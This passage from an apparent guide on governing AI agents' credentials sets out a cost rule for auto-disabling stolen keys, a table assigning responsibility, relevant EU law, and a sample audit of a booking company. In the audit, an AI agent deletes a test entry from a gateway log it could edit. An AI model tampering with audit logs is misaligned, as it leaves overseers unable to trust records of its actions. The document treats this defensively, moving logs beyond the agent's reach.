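An attacker can do a lot of damage while an agent waits for someone to wake up and approve a response. The third rule restricts only granting access, so an agent or a simple program may still disable a credential by itself, provided that a person can turn it back on.

Whether it should do so depends on the cost of a false alarm. Let p be the probability that an alarm is real, d the damage an attacker does each minute, w the minutes until a person responds, and c the cost of disabling the credential for nothing. Disabling it automatically is cheaper on average if

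p × d × w > (1 − p) × c.

Suppose one in ten alarms about theft of the agent's payment key is real, a thief takes €500 a minute, and the finance lead needs 20 minutes to respond at night. Waiting for the finance lead then costs an average of 0.1 × 500 × 20 = €1,000 per alarm. Disabling the key by mistake delays a few refunds until morning, which might cost €100, or an average of 0.9 × 100 = €90 per alarm. The program should therefore disable the key at once.

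For the website's database login, the program should call a person and wait. Disabling the login takes the booking site offline, at a cost of perhaps €5,000 a night. With a 0.9 chance that the alarm is false, the expected cost of disabling it is 0.9 × €5,000 = €4,500, far more than the €1,000 expected from waiting if the damage figures are the same. If more than a third of alarms were real, disabling the login immediately would be the better choice.

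A misled agent could misuse this power, so it should work only on a list of credentials people have chosen in advance. The list should exclude the emergency accounts and every key that decrypts data.

### Who answers when a key is lost

Four parties may have contributed to a failure, as they did in the PocketOS deletion. Each should answer for what it controls.

| Party | What it controls | What it should answer for |
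|---|---|---|
| Model developer | How the model behaves when it finds a credential or meets a refusal | Testing this behaviour, and telling customers when a new version changes it |
| Agent software vendor | Where the software saves credentials, what it logs and how people stop it | Defaults that leak keys, and controls that don't work as described |
| Cloud or service provider | Which tokens it offers, and how revocation and deletion work | Offering narrow tokens, and making revocation take effect |
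| Operator | Which keys the agent gets, and who else can use them | Following the seven rules, and dealing first with anyone harmed |

The participants in Singapore divided the work similarly. They asked model developers to report material changes, agent developers to build the systems that issue credentials, and the organisations deploying agents to manage those credentials from start to finish. Cloud platforms would tie each credential to its intended environment, so that a stolen one wouldn't work anywhere else.

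Responsibility should fall first on the operator because it is the only one of the four that knows what its data is worth and decides whether the agent gets the key, and its customers have no contract with anyone else. This may seem unfair, since a company of 40 people can't inspect a language model or bargain with its developer. Binding law already supports this approach, however. Under DORA, a financial firm that buys technology must "remain fully responsible" for its own duties, and under MiCA, custodians are liable to their clients for lost keys.

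The operator may be able to recover some of its losses from the others, but should check its contracts before relying on that. A new EU product liability directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and makes its manufacturer liable for harm from defects. Only individuals can claim compensation under the directive, and it excludes data used for professional purposes, so the booking company could not claim for lost business records. A contract can partly make up for this by requiring the vendor to report leaked credentials within a day and to preserve its logs.

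### An audit of the booking company

The booking company hires an outside auditor, who starts with the law. GDPR applies because the database holds guests' names and travel dates. PCI DSS applies through the company's card contract, but its rules on keys for stored card data don't, because the payment company stores the card numbers. DORA, Rule 17a-4, MiCA and the AI Act's high-risk duties don't apply to a hotel-booking firm. The seven rules are voluntary for the company, and the director adopts them.

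| Rule | What the auditor found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Named person | AWS lists one key that isn't in the inventory | Fail |
| Sole custody | The director decrypted samples under both AWS master keys, and two share holders rebuilt the backup key, all with the agent disabled | Pass |
| Self-granted access | AWS, Vault and the login service refused every attempt | Pass |
| Recovery time | Staff could search bookings after six and a half hours, against a stated limit of eight | Pass |
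| Logs | The agent deleted a test entry from the database gateway's log | Fail |
| Drills | The last drill was four months ago, and the company has fixed the fault it found | Pass |
| Lost keys | The finance lead revoked the test key in 12 minutes, but nobody knew who decides about telling the data-protection authority | Fail |

The unlisted key is a spare that the IT manager made to test the agent's permissions and then forgot. It encrypts nothing, so the manager schedules its deletion. The key still counts as a failure, because the auditor couldn't know it was harmless until someone checked.

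The serious finding is that the agent could edit the log, because the company had put the gateway on a server that the agent maintains. The manager moves the gateway to the broker's machine, which the agent can't access. Each entry now also goes straight to the director's separate AWS account, where storage rules prevent anyone from deleting it for a year. The old entries remain suspect because nobody can show that the agent didn't change them.

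The director decides whether to notify when a key is lost, and names the finance lead as deputy. They write a one-page form listing the questions they would have to answer: which data the key protected, whether anyone can still read it, whether an outsider may have the key, and when the company found out. The 72-hour notification period starts when the company finds out.

The auditor also points out that the agent's work goes beyond the six agencies' advice on low-risk tasks. The director could take the servers away from the agent, but the company would have to hire someone to run them. Instead, the director signs a note accepting the risk for six months and removes the agent's access to the server that holds the database unencrypted while running. The IT manager will maintain that server by hand.
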